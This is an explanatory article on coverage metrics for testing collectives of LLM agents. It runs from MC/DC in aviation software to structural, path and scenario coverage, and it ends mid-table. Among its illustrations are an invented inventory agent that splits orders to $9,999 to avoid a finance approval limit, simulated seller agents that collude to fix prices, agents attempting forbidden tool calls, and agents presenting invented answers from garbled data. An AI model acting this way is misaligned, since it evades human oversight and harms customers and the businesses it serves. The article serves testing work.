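# Coverage metrics for testing collectives of AI agents

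## What test coverage measures, and why agent collectives have no agreed version

Test coverage measures how much of a piece of software its tests have exercised. Programmers usually state it as a percentage, so a set of tests that runs 80 of a program's 100 lines has 80 percent line coverage. They use the figure to find untested code and to help decide when to stop testing. Regulators use it too, most strictly for aircraft software.

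Test coverage was developed for programs that people write line by line. Companies now also deploy AI agents, which are currently large language models (LLMs) that work in a loop: each plans a step, acts through tools such as email or a database, observes the result and starts again. Several agents form an agent collective when they exchange messages or act on the same surroundings, so that each affects what the others do. Some harmful outcomes, called collective failures, arise only from this interaction, so a tester who examines the agents one at a time will never see them. Researchers have proposed several coverage metrics for collectives, but testers have not agreed on any of them. The proposals draw on the logic of code coverage, which a very small program can illustrate.

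### Three measures on five lines of code

The program below responds to offers on a seller's behalf. It should accept an offer only if the price meets the seller's minimum and the seller still has stock.

```
1  answer = "refuse"
2  if offer >= minimum and stock > 0:
3      answer = "accept"
4      stock = stock - 1
5  send(answer)
```

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. One test with a minimum of 10, an offer of 12 and three items in stock runs all five lines, giving 100 percent statement coverage. But that test would still pass if the programmer had forgotten line 2 and accepted every offer. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) regard statement coverage as a minimal requirement at best. Their guide, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, was written by engineers from NASA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins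 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Branch coverage, which aviation documents call decision coverage, is the share of the possible outcomes of a program's decisions that occur during testing. Line 2 is the only decision here, and it has two outcomes. The offer of 12 with three items in stock produces one, and an offer of 8 with nothing in stock produces the other, so the two tests together reach 100 percent branch coverage. But they would not reveal the mistake if the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and` on line 2. Both parts of line 2 are true in one test and both are false in the other, and `or` and `and` give the same result in those cases.

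Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, catches it. A condition is a part of a decision that is true or false by itself, and line 2 has two of them. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

| Offer | Stock | Price high enough? | Stock left? | Answer with `and` | Answer with `or` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | yes | yes | accept | accept |
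| 8 | 3 | no | yes | refuse | accept |
| 12 | 0 | yes | no | refuse | accept |
| 8 | 0 | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The correct program accepts an offer of 12 at a stock of three. It refuses an offer of 8 at the same stock, where only the price differs, and an offer of 12 at a stock of zero, where only the stock differs. These three tests satisfy MC/DC, and *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) gives the same selection for any decision of the form "X and Y". They also expose the `or`, because the faulty program accepts the two offers that it should refuse.

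MC/DC exists because testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC needs as few as n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give counts for the most critical class of flight software, taken from five pieces of airborne equipment in 1995. In that code, 16,491 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had between 36 and 76. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 69 billion tests, while MC/DC would need as few as 37.

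### What aviation regulators ask for

DO-178C, a guidance document from the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE, grades airborne software by the harm a failure could do. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), level A, the most critical, requires MC/DC, level B decision coverage, and level C statement coverage. Level D requires no analysis of code structure.

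DO-178C is guidance. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of compliance among possible others, but a manufacturer who chooses it should then satisfy every objective for the software's level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position. Its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety and have the agency's approval. NASA is stricter about its own projects. *SWE-219*, in its software engineering handbook, requires 100 percent MC/DC for every safety-critical component, and any shortfall needs a waiver with reasons. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, cites an industry survey in which many respondents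 thought the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

The order of work matters as much as the coverage percentage. Under DO-178B, the edition that Hayhurst and colleagues explain, engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then check which code did not run. Unexecuted code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for. The requirements-based tests give evidence that the software does what its makers intended, and the coverage analysis gives evidence that it does nothing else. A collective failure is unintended behavior, so losing the evidence from coverage analysis is especially serious when the software is a group of agents.

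### Items, denominator, observation

*Coverage and Its Discontents* (Groce, Alipour and Gopinath, 2014) uses the testing author Beizer's definition of coverage: "any metric of completeness with respect to a test selection criterion". Any such metric needs a kind of item to count, the full set of those items as the denominator, and an observation that marks an item as exercised.

| Metric | Item | Denominator in the five-line program | Observation that counts |
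|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | a statement | 5 | the statement runs at least once |
| Branch coverage | an outcome of a decision | 2 | the decision comes out that way at least once |
| MC/DC | a condition | 2 | two tests differ only in that condition, and the outcome flips |

For ordinary code, a tool produces the denominator by reading the source file and listing the statements, and two testers who use the same tool get the same list. But the list includes only code that was written. Suppose the seller should refuse buyers on a blacklist, and the programmer forgot to write the check. The missing check isn't counted, so all three measures can still reach 100 percent. Hayhurst and colleagues make the general point that tests written from code cannot reveal a requirement that the code leaves out.

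A coverage metric becomes an adequacy criterion when someone adds a rule for when testing is complete, as DO-178C does with MC/DC for level A software. The rule is only as good as the metric's denominator, which is the set of items that tests are supposed to cover.

### The oracle

Coverage doesn't show whether the program did the right thing. Judging that requires an oracle, which is whatever determines whether a test's outcome was acceptable. Groce and colleagues point out that an oracle may be trivial, if it only checks whether the program crashed, or extremely hard to build. They say the easiest way to check a file system is to compare it with another one that works.

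Much of the appeal of coverage is that it needs no oracle. A tester can compute it even when every test passes, which is when the quality of a set of tests is hardest to judge. But in the seller's program, a tester who runs all four offers from the table through the faulty `or` version reaches 100 percent on every measure above without ever checking the answers. Practitioners still use coverage as a proxy for the ability to find faults, though its value as a proxy has long been disputed.

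### Safe agents and unsafe collectives

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* for organisations that control every agent in their system. Even in such systems, they warn, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The failures they list include cascades, in which one agent's error spreads to the others, and what they call monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.

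One of their illustrations is an imagined retailer with two agents. The inventory agent tries to keep products available, and the cash agent tries to tie up as little money as possible in unsold goods. The inventory agent orders three months of buffer stock. The cash agent starts delaying the orders, so the inventory agent marks all of them critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and alternates between having too little stock and too much, yet both agents meet their own targets. Tests of each agent against its own target would therefore miss the failure, though an invented example can't show how often such failures happen.

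The problem grows when agents from different companies interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for the Australian government, distinguishes systems under one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. Some failures in open environments are beyond the controls of any single organisation. The paper also cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, for the finding that interactions between agents introduce further risks. Open environments are the worst case for coverage because a tester cannot list the agents, let alone what they might do to one another.

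For testing before release, the 2025 guidance relies on simulation, in which the real agents act in a virtual environment while testers observe what happens. Reid and colleagues call it "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing for multi-agent systems". A full simulation includes the agents with their prompts and tools, the channels between them, and the guardrails and monitoring that will be used in deployment. Testers can vary these parts, add agents, cut communication or plant a faulty participant. Reid and colleagues do not think simulation is enough for confident assurance, and want it followed by sandboxed testing, a limited pilot and monitoring after release.

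They also ask how fully a set of simulations covers the possible interactions and reveals the failures that could occur in deployment, which they call content validity. This is the coverage question, and they do not answer it with a number.

### A market with three sellers and three buyers

An invented example shows what a coverage number for agent collectives would have to capture. Three sellers and three buyers, all AI agents, trade in a simulated market. The testers control five factors. X and Y stand for two different language models.

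| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Seller models | all X, all Y, mixed |
| Private messages | off, on |
| Length | 10, 30 or 100 rounds |
| Demand | steady, shock |
| Memory between runs | off, on |

A run is one simulation of the market from start to finish. The sellers settle on a common high price only if all three run model X, private messages are on and the run lasts 100 rounds. Demand and memory make no difference. The five factors allow 72 combinations of settings, and the failure occurs in four of them. Testing a model X seller as the only seller in the market doesn't reveal the failure, because it has no other seller to agree with.

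The failure can be written as a decision with three conditions joined by `and`. If that decision appeared in source code, a tester could read it and satisfy MC/DC with four tests, but no line of code contains it. A tester who starts with the plainest market (all Y, no private messages, 10 rounds) and changes one factor at a time will see ordinary prices every time, because no single change from that starting point causes the failure. MC/DC takes few tests for code because the engineer can see the expression and knows what values to give the other conditions while changing one.

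The oracle is also harder to define here. A rule that flags any high price would raise false alarms after a demand shock, when high prices may be legitimate. The oracle has to compare the sellers' prices with what independent sellers would have charged in the same conditions, or read the messages. Human readers are slow and expensive. A second language model can read the messages at scale, but Reid and colleagues want testers to check such a judge against a sample labelled by humans, and to repeat the check after any significant change to the system.

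### What code coverage loses in a collective

Rewriting the seller as an LLM agent shrinks the five lines to about one, which sends the model everything that has happened so far and passes on its reply. Testing a single offer gives that line 100 percent coverage. The decision about price and stock now happens inside the model, and no source file lists its possible outcomes.

Real agents come with a good deal of ordinary code around the model, known as the harness, which reads the model's replies, calls tools and manages memory. Code coverage works for the harness, and developers' tests could cover more of it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten widely used open-source agent systems, five of them with several agents, and focused on the harness code that depends on what the model returns. On average, the developers' own tests reached 44 percent of the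 lines and 41 percent of the branches in that code. Line coverage ranged from 5 percent in RD-Agent, a system for data-driven research, to 93 percent in the coding agent Kimi Code.

Bringing all ten to 100 percent coverage would make the harnesses sounder, but the tests would still miss the price-fixing. The line of code that delivers a private message runs the same way whether the message is a greeting or a proposal to raise prices. Two 10-round runs of the market, one with private messages, memory and the demand shock switched on and one with all three off, would cover both sides of every on/off branch for those switches, and neither would show anything wrong.

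*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) observes that LLMs produce their replies partly at random, so the same test can pass today and fail tomorrow with no change to the system. Statement coverage counts a statement as covered after one execution. In a collective, a failure that occurs in one run out of twenty has about a 60 percent chance of not appearing in ten runs, so somebody has to decide how many runs an item needs before it counts as exercised. Randomness also weakens the MC/DC comparison, because if two runs with identical settings can end differently, a different outcome is weak evidence that the factor the tester changed caused it.

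Coverage is also complicated by history. In the five-line program, only the stock level carries over from one offer to the next, but an LLM agent's choices depend on the messages and events it has accumulated. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may behave completely differently after several rounds than at the start. To correct for imperfect simulations, they suggest estimating the failure rate in deployment by multiplying the rate seen in simulation by a safety factor. This makes sense when the simulation has produced some failures, but a thousand 10-round runs of the market produce none, so the estimate would be zero whatever the safety factor.

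A collective has too many possible joint behaviours to enumerate. If each of the six traders names one of ten prices in every round, one round has a million possible outcomes and ten rounds have 10⁶⁰ possible price histories, not counting messages. A seventh trader raises that to 10⁷⁰. These totals also depend on how the tester chose to divide up prices, since prices in cents would give a different figure from prices in whole dollars. A tool can read the denominator for code coverage from the code itself, but a collective has a denominator only after somebody has decided which differences matter.

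Even with a carefully chosen metric, coverage figures can quickly go out of date, because a new tool or a reworded prompt can change how the whole group behaves. Reid and colleagues treat an agent after such a change as effectively a different agent, so earlier figures describe the old collective.

### Current practice

Huo and colleagues find that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing". Practitioners instead test edge cases, sample trajectories (ordered records of a run), group similar user queries together, or set an acceptable failure rate. Each project makes these judgments for itself, so nobody can compare one project's testing with another's. Huo and colleagues want metrics that count tool use, delegation between agents, memory states and effects on the environment, and that allow for randomness. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*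 (2026) describes this kind of adequacy as "comparatively underdeveloped" for systems with several agents and offers four criteria based on the agents, tools and delegations that a system declares.

Without a shared denominator, the same test run can have very different coverage figures. Suppose a team runs the market once for 10 rounds, with private messages on, and every pair of sellers exchanges a message. Coverage is 100 percent if the team counts pairs of sellers in contact (three out of three), but 1.4 percent if it counts combinations of settings (one out of 72).

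## Counting the agents, tools and handoffs that a system declares

Developers specify part of a collective before it runs. They name the agents in code or configuration, give each one its tools, and often fix which agent may pass work to which. This declared structure is the closest thing a collective has to source code. A program can list its parts, and coverage is the share of those parts that at least one test has exercised. Researchers measured coverage this way well before language models, on agents whose every option a programmer had written.

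### Plans and protocols

The agents in that early work mostly followed the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. A BDI agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, receives goals, and picks a plan for each goal from a library that its programmer wrote in advance. *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) describes an agent with three plans for getting home: take the train if one is imminent, cycle if it isn't raining and a bicycle is available, or take the bus, which is always possible. If a plan fails, the agent tries another that suits the situation.

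Low and colleagues proposed coverage criteria for such agents in 1999. They drew two graphs of an agent, according to Ur Rehman and Nadeem's *An Approach to Model Based Testing of Multiagent Systems* (2015). In one, each node is a plan and each link is a message or event that triggers a plan. In the other, the nodes are the statements inside the plans. A tester can aim to cover every node, every link or every path, and some of the criteria also depend on whether a plan succeeded or failed. Covering the plans alone is easy. A single run would cover all three if the agent set off by bicycle and got a puncture, found that the train wasn't running and took the bus.

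These criteria apply to the inside of a single agent. Miller and colleagues defined criteria for the messages between agents, which in such systems follow a protocol, a written set of rules about who may send what and in which order. One set of criteria uses only the protocol, and another also considers the plans that send and receive each message. Ur Rehman and Nadeem added what the agents sense in the outside world (percepts) and what they do to it (actions). They convert a protocol into a graph with a node for every message, action and percept. Repeated stretches of the protocol become loops, and optional ones become alternative routes. Message coverage is complete when every message node lies on at least one test path, and action and percept coverage work the same way.

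Ur Rehman and Nadeem's tool lists the paths that tests should follow, but they left generating the inputs that would send the agents down those paths for later work. With BDI agents this gap is manageable, because the programmer wrote the condition that selects each plan and can see from it what will trigger the plan. Nobody can work out in advance what will make an LLM agent hand a customer to another agent, so recent methods have to find out by trying different inputs.

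### How many tests the structure demands

Winikoff and Cranefield asked whether it is possible to test a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent adequately. They counted complete paths through the program because an agent's history matters. If a failed plan has already changed the agent's surroundings, pursuing a goal may go differently than it would have at the start.

Winikoff and Cranefield give an example with a single goal and two plans, one made up of actions a, b and c and the other of actions d and e. If nothing can go wrong, there are two paths. But any action may fail, and the agent then switches to the other plan. If the agent starts with a, b and c, it either succeeds or fails at one of three points, and after each failure the other plan can succeed or fail at one of two points. That makes 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 paths. Starting with d and e gives 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 more, so five actions produce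 19 paths. Winikoff and Cranefield found that this switching after failures enlarged the space of behaviours far more than they had expected.

Covering every path is the most demanding of the usual criteria. Covering every branch, which researchers on BDI agents call the all-edges criterion, is much less demanding. A program with ten yes/no decisions in a row has 1,024 paths, but two tests, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no, cover every branch. Winikoff calculated how many tests the all-edges criterion needs for four BDI programs in *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016) and raised the figures in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017). The table gives the 2017 figures, and its last column gives the most tests an ordinary program of the same size would need if 1 percent of its statements handled errors.

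| Goals | Plans | Actions | Paths that end in success | Tests to cover every branch | Most tests for an ordinary program of that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 42 | 62 | 6 × 10¹² | 141 | 122 |
| 91 | 273 | 363 | 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 259 | 518 | 776 | 2 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 157 | 471 | 627 | 3 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 | 4,362 |

Covering every branch of a BDI program takes many tests but is feasible, unlike covering every path. In three of the four cases, the BDI program still needs more tests for branch coverage than the ordinary one. Winikoff stresses that testers regard branch coverage as a minimum, and that path coverage may suit agents better because their behavior depends on history. Like branch coverage, most recent metrics for LLM collectives are feasible but ignore history. They count each declared part once, however the agents came to use it.

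### Thirteen obligations at an airline

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, by Nafiseh Kahani and Mojtaba Bagherzadeh, applies this approach to collectives built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for connecting LLM agents to tools and to one another. Their main example is an airline customer-service system from OpenAI's published sample code. A triage agent hands each passenger's request to a specialist. The FAQ agent answers questions about flights with a lookup tool, and the seat-booking agent changes seats with an update tool. Both specialists can hand the conversation back to the triage agent.

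The method starts with a program that loads the sample code, inspects the agents it defines, and builds a graph with agents and tools as nodes. Links show which tools each agent may use, which tools it may not use, and which agents it may hand over to. The program then keeps only the agents that a conversation can reach from the entry point through a chain of handoffs.

The graph yields four sets of obligations, which are the items that tests have to exercise. The airline system has 13.

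| Set | Items in the airline system | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable agents | triage, FAQ, seat booking | 3 |
| Allowed tool uses | FAQ agent uses lookup; seat agent uses update | 2 |
| Restricted tool uses | triage and lookup; triage and update; FAQ agent and update; seat agent and lookup | 4 |
| Handoffs | triage to FAQ agent and back; triage to seat agent and back | 4 |

Each set's score is the number of its obligations that at least one test exercised, divided by the total number in the set. An empty set counts as fully covered, so a system that declares no handoffs has 100 percent handoff coverage.

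A language model then writes a scenario for each obligation as a customer message. To reach the seat-booking agent, it wrote a request to change a seat. The message must not name the target agent or tool, since a customer wouldn't know those names and an instruction to call a particular tool would prove little. One scenario can cover two obligations if meeting one entails meeting the other. For example, a test in which the FAQ agent uses its lookup tool also shows that a conversation can reach the FAQ agent.

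The test program, rather than the language model that wrote the scenario, decides whether the scenario worked. It runs the message through the agents and records which agents acted, which tools they called and which handoffs took place. It accepts the scenario only if that record contains the event in question. Otherwise, it tells the model what happened and the model rewrites the message, up to five attempts in all. If every attempt fails, the obligation counts as unmet.

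Kahani and Bagherzadeh show one of these sequences in full, from another sample system in which a general assistant should hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first message, written in Spanish, asked for help with a translation, and the general assistant replied in Spanish itself. The second asked for an explanation in Spanish and, if necessary, a transfer to a fluent speaker, but the general assistant answered in English. It answered the third in Spanish, again without a handoff. The fourth asked for Spanish or for a connection to someone who could assist in Spanish, and the general assistant handed over.

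The coverage report correctly marks that handoff as exercised. But a developer might learn more from the three attempts that didn't count, especially the one in which a customer asked for Spanish and got English. This kind of coverage shows that a model can trigger a handoff by revising a message until it works, but it doesn't measure how often the handoff happens when it should.

### Why a call that never happens doesn't count

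For most obligations, the evidence is an event in the record. Restrictions are harder to check because a restriction can hold without producing any event. Suppose a passenger asks about baggage, and the FAQ agent answers without calling the seat-update tool, which it isn't allowed to use. The restriction wasn't broken, but it wasn't tested. If the absence of a violation counted as coverage, a test consisting of the word "hello" would cover all four of the airline's restrictions.

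Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore require positive evidence that the agent encountered the restriction, such as a refusal, a blocked call or an attempted call. Their experiments use the narrowest version of this requirement, counting an obligation as exercised only if the agent tries to use the forbidden tool. Each forbidden tool is a dummy that records any attempt and returns a refusal, and the scenario writer tries to tempt the agent into using it.

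A high score is therefore a bad sign, because a restriction counts as exercised only when an agent makes the forbidden call. If the agent never makes it, the record doesn't show whether the agent resisted or the test tempted it too weakly. In the airline system, tests exercised both allowed tool uses and all four handoffs, and so reached all three agents, but no scenario drew the forbidden call it was designed to provoke. The tests covered nine of 13 obligations, or 69 percent, even though the system did everything its developers wanted.

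In the airline scenario designed to tempt the seat-booking agent into using the lookup tool, the triage agent attempted to use it instead, which is also on the list of restrictions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh report this separately as an off-target attempt and cite it as evidence that their recording works. But under their formula, an obligation is covered if any test exercises it, so the restricted score should arguably be one out of four instead of zero.

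The dummies also change what the test measures. If a deployment doesn't give an agent a tool, the agent can't call it, whatever a customer writes. Attempts to call the dummy then show what the agent would do if a later configuration change gave it the real tool by mistake. This is useful to know, but it isn't a vulnerability in the present system.

### Ten systems, one run each

The full evaluation covers ten collectives, taken from OpenAI's examples and from public projects that use the same toolkit. Together they have 49 reachable agents, 47 tools and 403 obligations.

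| Obligation | Exercised | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed tool use | 45 | 65 | 69% |
| Handoff | 31 | 41 | 76% |
| Restricted tool use (attempted) | 23 | 248 | 9% |

These figures come from the paper's table of results. The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48 for the first two rows, but those numbers are inconsistent with the paper's count of 403 obligations. The table has no row for reaching agents because Kahani and Bagherzadeh concentrated on the obligations that need more specific evidence.

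The scores mostly reflect how far an item is from the entry point. In the four systems where every tool is at most one handoff away, the tests exercised all seven allowed tool uses. Most misses came from tools two handoffs away and from specialists with overlapping jobs, where the coordinating agent sent the request to a different specialist than intended.

Some misses came from how the extraction program recorded handoffs. One investment system accounts for 24 of the 65 allowed tool uses, and the tests exercised only 13 of those 24. Many of the other 11 were handoffs recorded as tools, which the test program couldn't call as tools. Without this system, the score would be 32 of 41, or 78 percent. Code coverage has the same problem with lines that no input can reach, but a programmer can often show that a line is unreachable. With an LLM agent, a handoff that never happens in testing could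 be impossible, rare, or triggered only by a message the tests didn't include.

Some of the forbidden calls were plausible mistakes. In one research system, the coordinating agent responded to a request for immediate sources by calling the source-gathering tool itself when it should have passed the job to the search specialist. Six of the ten systems produced at least one such attempt.

Restrictions make up 248 of the 403 obligations because every agent-tool pair that the developers didn't allow counts as a restriction. In all ten systems, the allowed and restricted pairs add up to the number of agents multiplied by the number of tools. One system, with twelve agents and twelve tools, accounts for 132 of the restrictions and took nearly half of the evaluation's eleven hours of running time. Giving it a thirteenth agent with a tool of its own would add one allowed use and 24 restrictions.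 This denominator is finite and easy to compute, but it grows roughly with the square of the collective's size.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation once, using GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, both to write the scenarios and to run the agents. They present the numbers as evidence that the method is feasible, and say that estimating how much the results vary would take repeated runs. The lack of repeated runs matters most for the restrictions, because five attempts can easily miss a forbidden call that an agent makes only occasionally. A zero in the restricted column is therefore weak evidence that a restriction holds.

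They also tested tool failures by making the airline system's tools return garbled data. The agents sometimes turned this data into plausible-looking answers, which passed because the test checked only that the agent had called the tool, that nothing had crashed, and that the reply contained some content and no raw error message. Every item was covered, even though some passengers would have received invented information.

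### When a language model writes the list

A collective can use every allowed tool and handoff and still do things in the wrong order. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts whole sequences instead of separate tools and handoffs. The tool's name stands for "Fuzzing LLM-Based Multi-Agents for Revealing Errors", and it works on collectives built with AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for multi-agent applications. Fuzzing runs a program many times on automatically varied inputs and favors the variations that reach something new.

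FLARE starts from the application's source code, including the prompts. One language-model agent writes a specification of what the application should do, which later serves as the test oracle. Another writes two lists that serve as the denominators for measuring coverage. The first contains the legal paths, meaning the orders in which the agents may act under the application's rules. The second contains each agent's individual behaviors, extracted from the prompts and tool descriptions.

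FLARE then fuzzes the application, keeping the wording of the task fixed because a different task would need a different specification. It varies one agent's language model or its temperature, which controls how random the replies are. If the application lets agents speak in any order, FLARE also shuffles the initial order. After each run, it compares the sequence of agents with the list of legal paths. If the match isn't exact, it applies looser rules, such as merging consecutive messages from the same agent, and a language model judges whether the run fits. Coverage between agents is the fraction of the listed paths that runs have followed.

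Hui and colleagues' running example is a system that makes short videos with four agents: a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. There is one legal path if the developers fix the order, and two if the agents can choose it, because the voice actor and the graphic designer both need only the script and can swap places. A system with a fixed order therefore covers 100 percent of its legal paths as soon as one run finishes in that order, regardless of what the agents produced.

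The paths in the video application were easy to cover. FLARE covered 100 percent of them, and so did all three tools that Hui and colleagues compared it with, two of which scramble input without regard to its meaning. FLARE still recorded four failures in the application. Hui and colleagues also describe a configuration error that forbids any agent to speak twice in a row. The director has to speak again to end the job after making the video, so it gets stuck in a loop.

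Besides the tasks in the prompts, the list of individual behaviors includes three kinds of misbehavior: an agent that produces nothing for three turns, a conversation that continues pointlessly after it should have ended, and an agent that drifts away from its assignment. An application that never misbehaves can't reach 100 percent coverage, so Hui and colleagues give a second figure that leaves these items out.

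Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 open-source applications with 80 to 550 lines of code each. The main reported results are 96.9 percent coverage of legal paths and 91.1 percent coverage of individual behaviors, although the paper's tables give the second figure as 91.4. The best of the comparison tools reached 87.4 and 90.1 percent. Hui and colleagues see no significant difference in the coverage of individual behaviors, and attribute this to the applications being so simple that any ordinary run exercises most of what the agents can do. If the misbehaviors are left out, FLARE scores 100 percent, and so does LLM-Fuzzer, a tool designed to provoke harmful replies from a single model.

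FLARE's lead in path coverage depends partly on a few all-or-nothing scores. In a chess simulation, FLARE scored 100 percent and the other tools scored zero. With only 16 applications, one such result moves an average by about six points.

FLARE reported 61 failures, five of them crashes, while the comparison tools reported six, four and two crashes. In the largest group, 25 of the other 56 failures, agents didn't carry out their assigned tasks properly. For example, an agent instructed to analyze property listings in Rome processed data for Milan. An agent can make that mistake while speaking exactly when it should, so path coverage wouldn't reveal it. The comparison tools couldn't have reported it either, because they detect only crashes. The 56 failures are therefore evidence for FLARE's oracle. They don't show that FLARE's coverage metric led it to failures that the other tools' runs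 had missed, since nobody checked those runs with the same oracle.

The language model behind FLARE also affects the coverage figures. Hui and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1:

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of legal paths | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Coverage of individual behaviors | 91.4% | 81.6% |
| Failures other than crashes | 56 | 67 |

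Hui and colleagues read this as a sign that the method is robust. But the applications were the same in both cases, and the version with lower coverage reported more failures. A ten-point drop could mean that Gemini wrote a longer list, that it was stricter in matching runs to the list, or that the runs differed. If coverage depends on which model measures it, it is of little use for comparing two sets of tests.

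Two of the researchers checked the specifications independently, with a third settling disagreements, and found only three errors in 64 parts. This supports the oracle, but the lists of paths and behaviors come from a separate step. An omission there would be hard to notice, because a legal path that the model omits is also missing from the denominator, which raises the score.

### Five ratios and their mean

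*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) offers a broader set of five metrics, each between 0 and 1, for regression testing, which checks whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model.

Tool coverage is the number of tools that the tests used divided by the number available, so tests that use three tools out of ten score 0.3. Bhardwaj notes that it ignores how the agent uses a tool. One trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones. Boundary coverage is meant to help with this. It measures how many of the smallest and largest values that each setting of each tool accepts, such as an empty list or a price of zero, the tests have come close to. For text and other settings without a natural minimum and maximum, the tester has to choose representative extremes.

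In decision-path coverage, a path is the sequence of actions in a run, with the tool used at each, and two runs follow the same path only if their sequences are identical. FLARE divides by the number of legal paths on a list, but an agent that is free to choose its next step may have no such list. Bhardwaj suggests two replacements. If the developers have written out the agent's possible steps as a graph, a program can list the paths up to a certain length. Otherwise, the tester estimates the total using Chao1, a formula from ecology based on how many paths have appeared only once or twice. This estimate can jump when a test finds a new path, so coverage sometimes falls after an additional test. A team that blocks releases below a certain score could therefore fail the check because it ran more tests.

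Model coverage is the share of an agent's declared language models that the tests have included. The team declares which models it intends to support, so a team that declares only one gets full coverage by testing it. The remaining part measures how many different states the agent has been in, which depends on a rule for grouping states.

Bhardwaj combines the five with a geometric mean, the fifth root of their product:

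overall coverage = (tool × path × state × boundary × model)^(1/5)

The framework combines its five coverage scores with a geometric mean because this penalizes imbalance. With model coverage at 0.1, tool coverage at 1 and the other three at 0.8, the geometric mean is 0.55, while an ordinary average would be 0.70. If the tests leave out one part completely, the overall score is zero. Teams can give the parts different weights. The framework also uses the scores to choose the next test by finding the part furthest below its target and generating an input to raise its coverage, such as one designed to trigger an unused tool.

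The single number is convenient for an automatic check before release, but a reader can't see from it which part is weak. A score of 0.55 could also come from five mediocre parts. The larger problem is that Bhardwaj defines an agent by its prompt, tools, model and control logic, and none of the five parts counts anything that passes between two agents. Averaging the scores of all the agents in a collective would still only measure them separately.

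A test suite can reach full model coverage and still miss failures that depend on which models run together. In the simulated market, the sellers fix prices only if all three run model X. A single run with a mix of X and Y sellers reaches 100 percent model coverage but cannot reveal the price-fixing. A run with three X sellers could reveal it, but on its own would score 50 percent.

### Thirty links in ten rounds

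The market has six declared agents. If each may write to all the others, there are 6 × 5 = 30 message links, counting each direction separately. Suppose the testers run the market once for ten rounds, with three X sellers and private messages on, and every trader writes to every other at least once. That run covers all six agents and all 30 links. If each trader also uses each of its tools, it covers all the tools too.

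Prices stay normal throughout the run because the price-fixing takes 100 rounds. The run had two of the three conditions for the failure, and the metric doesn't count the third. The declaration specifies which agents may write to which others, but not how long they will keep writing or how earlier messages will change the effect of later ones. Winikoff and Cranefield used path coverage to account for this kind of dependence on history, and their numbers show why it is impractical.

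Restrictions don't help much either. The airline's developers could forbid an agent to use a tool, because the configuration can specify which agents may use which tools. The market's developers want sellers to be able to write to each other, perhaps about deliveries, but not to discuss prices, and discussing prices would use an allowed tool over an allowed link. The sellers might also coordinate without messages, by reacting to one another's posted prices, which a list of declared links would leave out.

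If the testers made the same run ten times longer, the sellers would have time to reach their agreement, but the score would still be 30 out of 30.

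## Dividing the possible scenarios into cells

Scenario cells account for the conditions in which agents meet, such as how long a run lasts, which declared structure leaves out. The tester chooses a few factors that describe a test, divides each into a small number of levels, and treats each combination of levels as a cell. Coverage is the share of cells that at least one run has reached.

Each of the market's 72 combinations of settings is a cell. Running each cell once would expose the price-fixing, which needs three X sellers, private messages and 100 rounds. If each of the six traders calls its language model once per round, those 72 runs take about 20,000 calls, which many teams could afford. But every new factor multiplies the number of cells. Adding a three-level factor would give 216 cells, and adding ten on/off switches instead would give 73,728.

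### Covering pairs and triples of levels

Combinatorial testing asks for less than a run in every cell. Under t-way coverage, every combination of levels of any t factors has to appear in at least one test. Testers call the case of t = 2 pairwise testing. In the market, "all X with 100 rounds" is one pair of levels and "messages on with a demand shock" is another. Seller models and length form nine pairs between them, and the five factors form 57 altogether. Each run covers ten pairs at once, so a small set of runs can cover them all. These nine do:

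| Run | Seller models | Length | Private messages | Demand | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all X | 10 | on | shock | on |
| 2 | all X | 30 | off | steady | on |
| 3 | all X | 100 | off | steady | off |
| 4 | all Y | 10 | off | steady | off |
| 5 | all Y | 30 | on | steady | off |
| 6 | all Y | 100 | off | shock | on |
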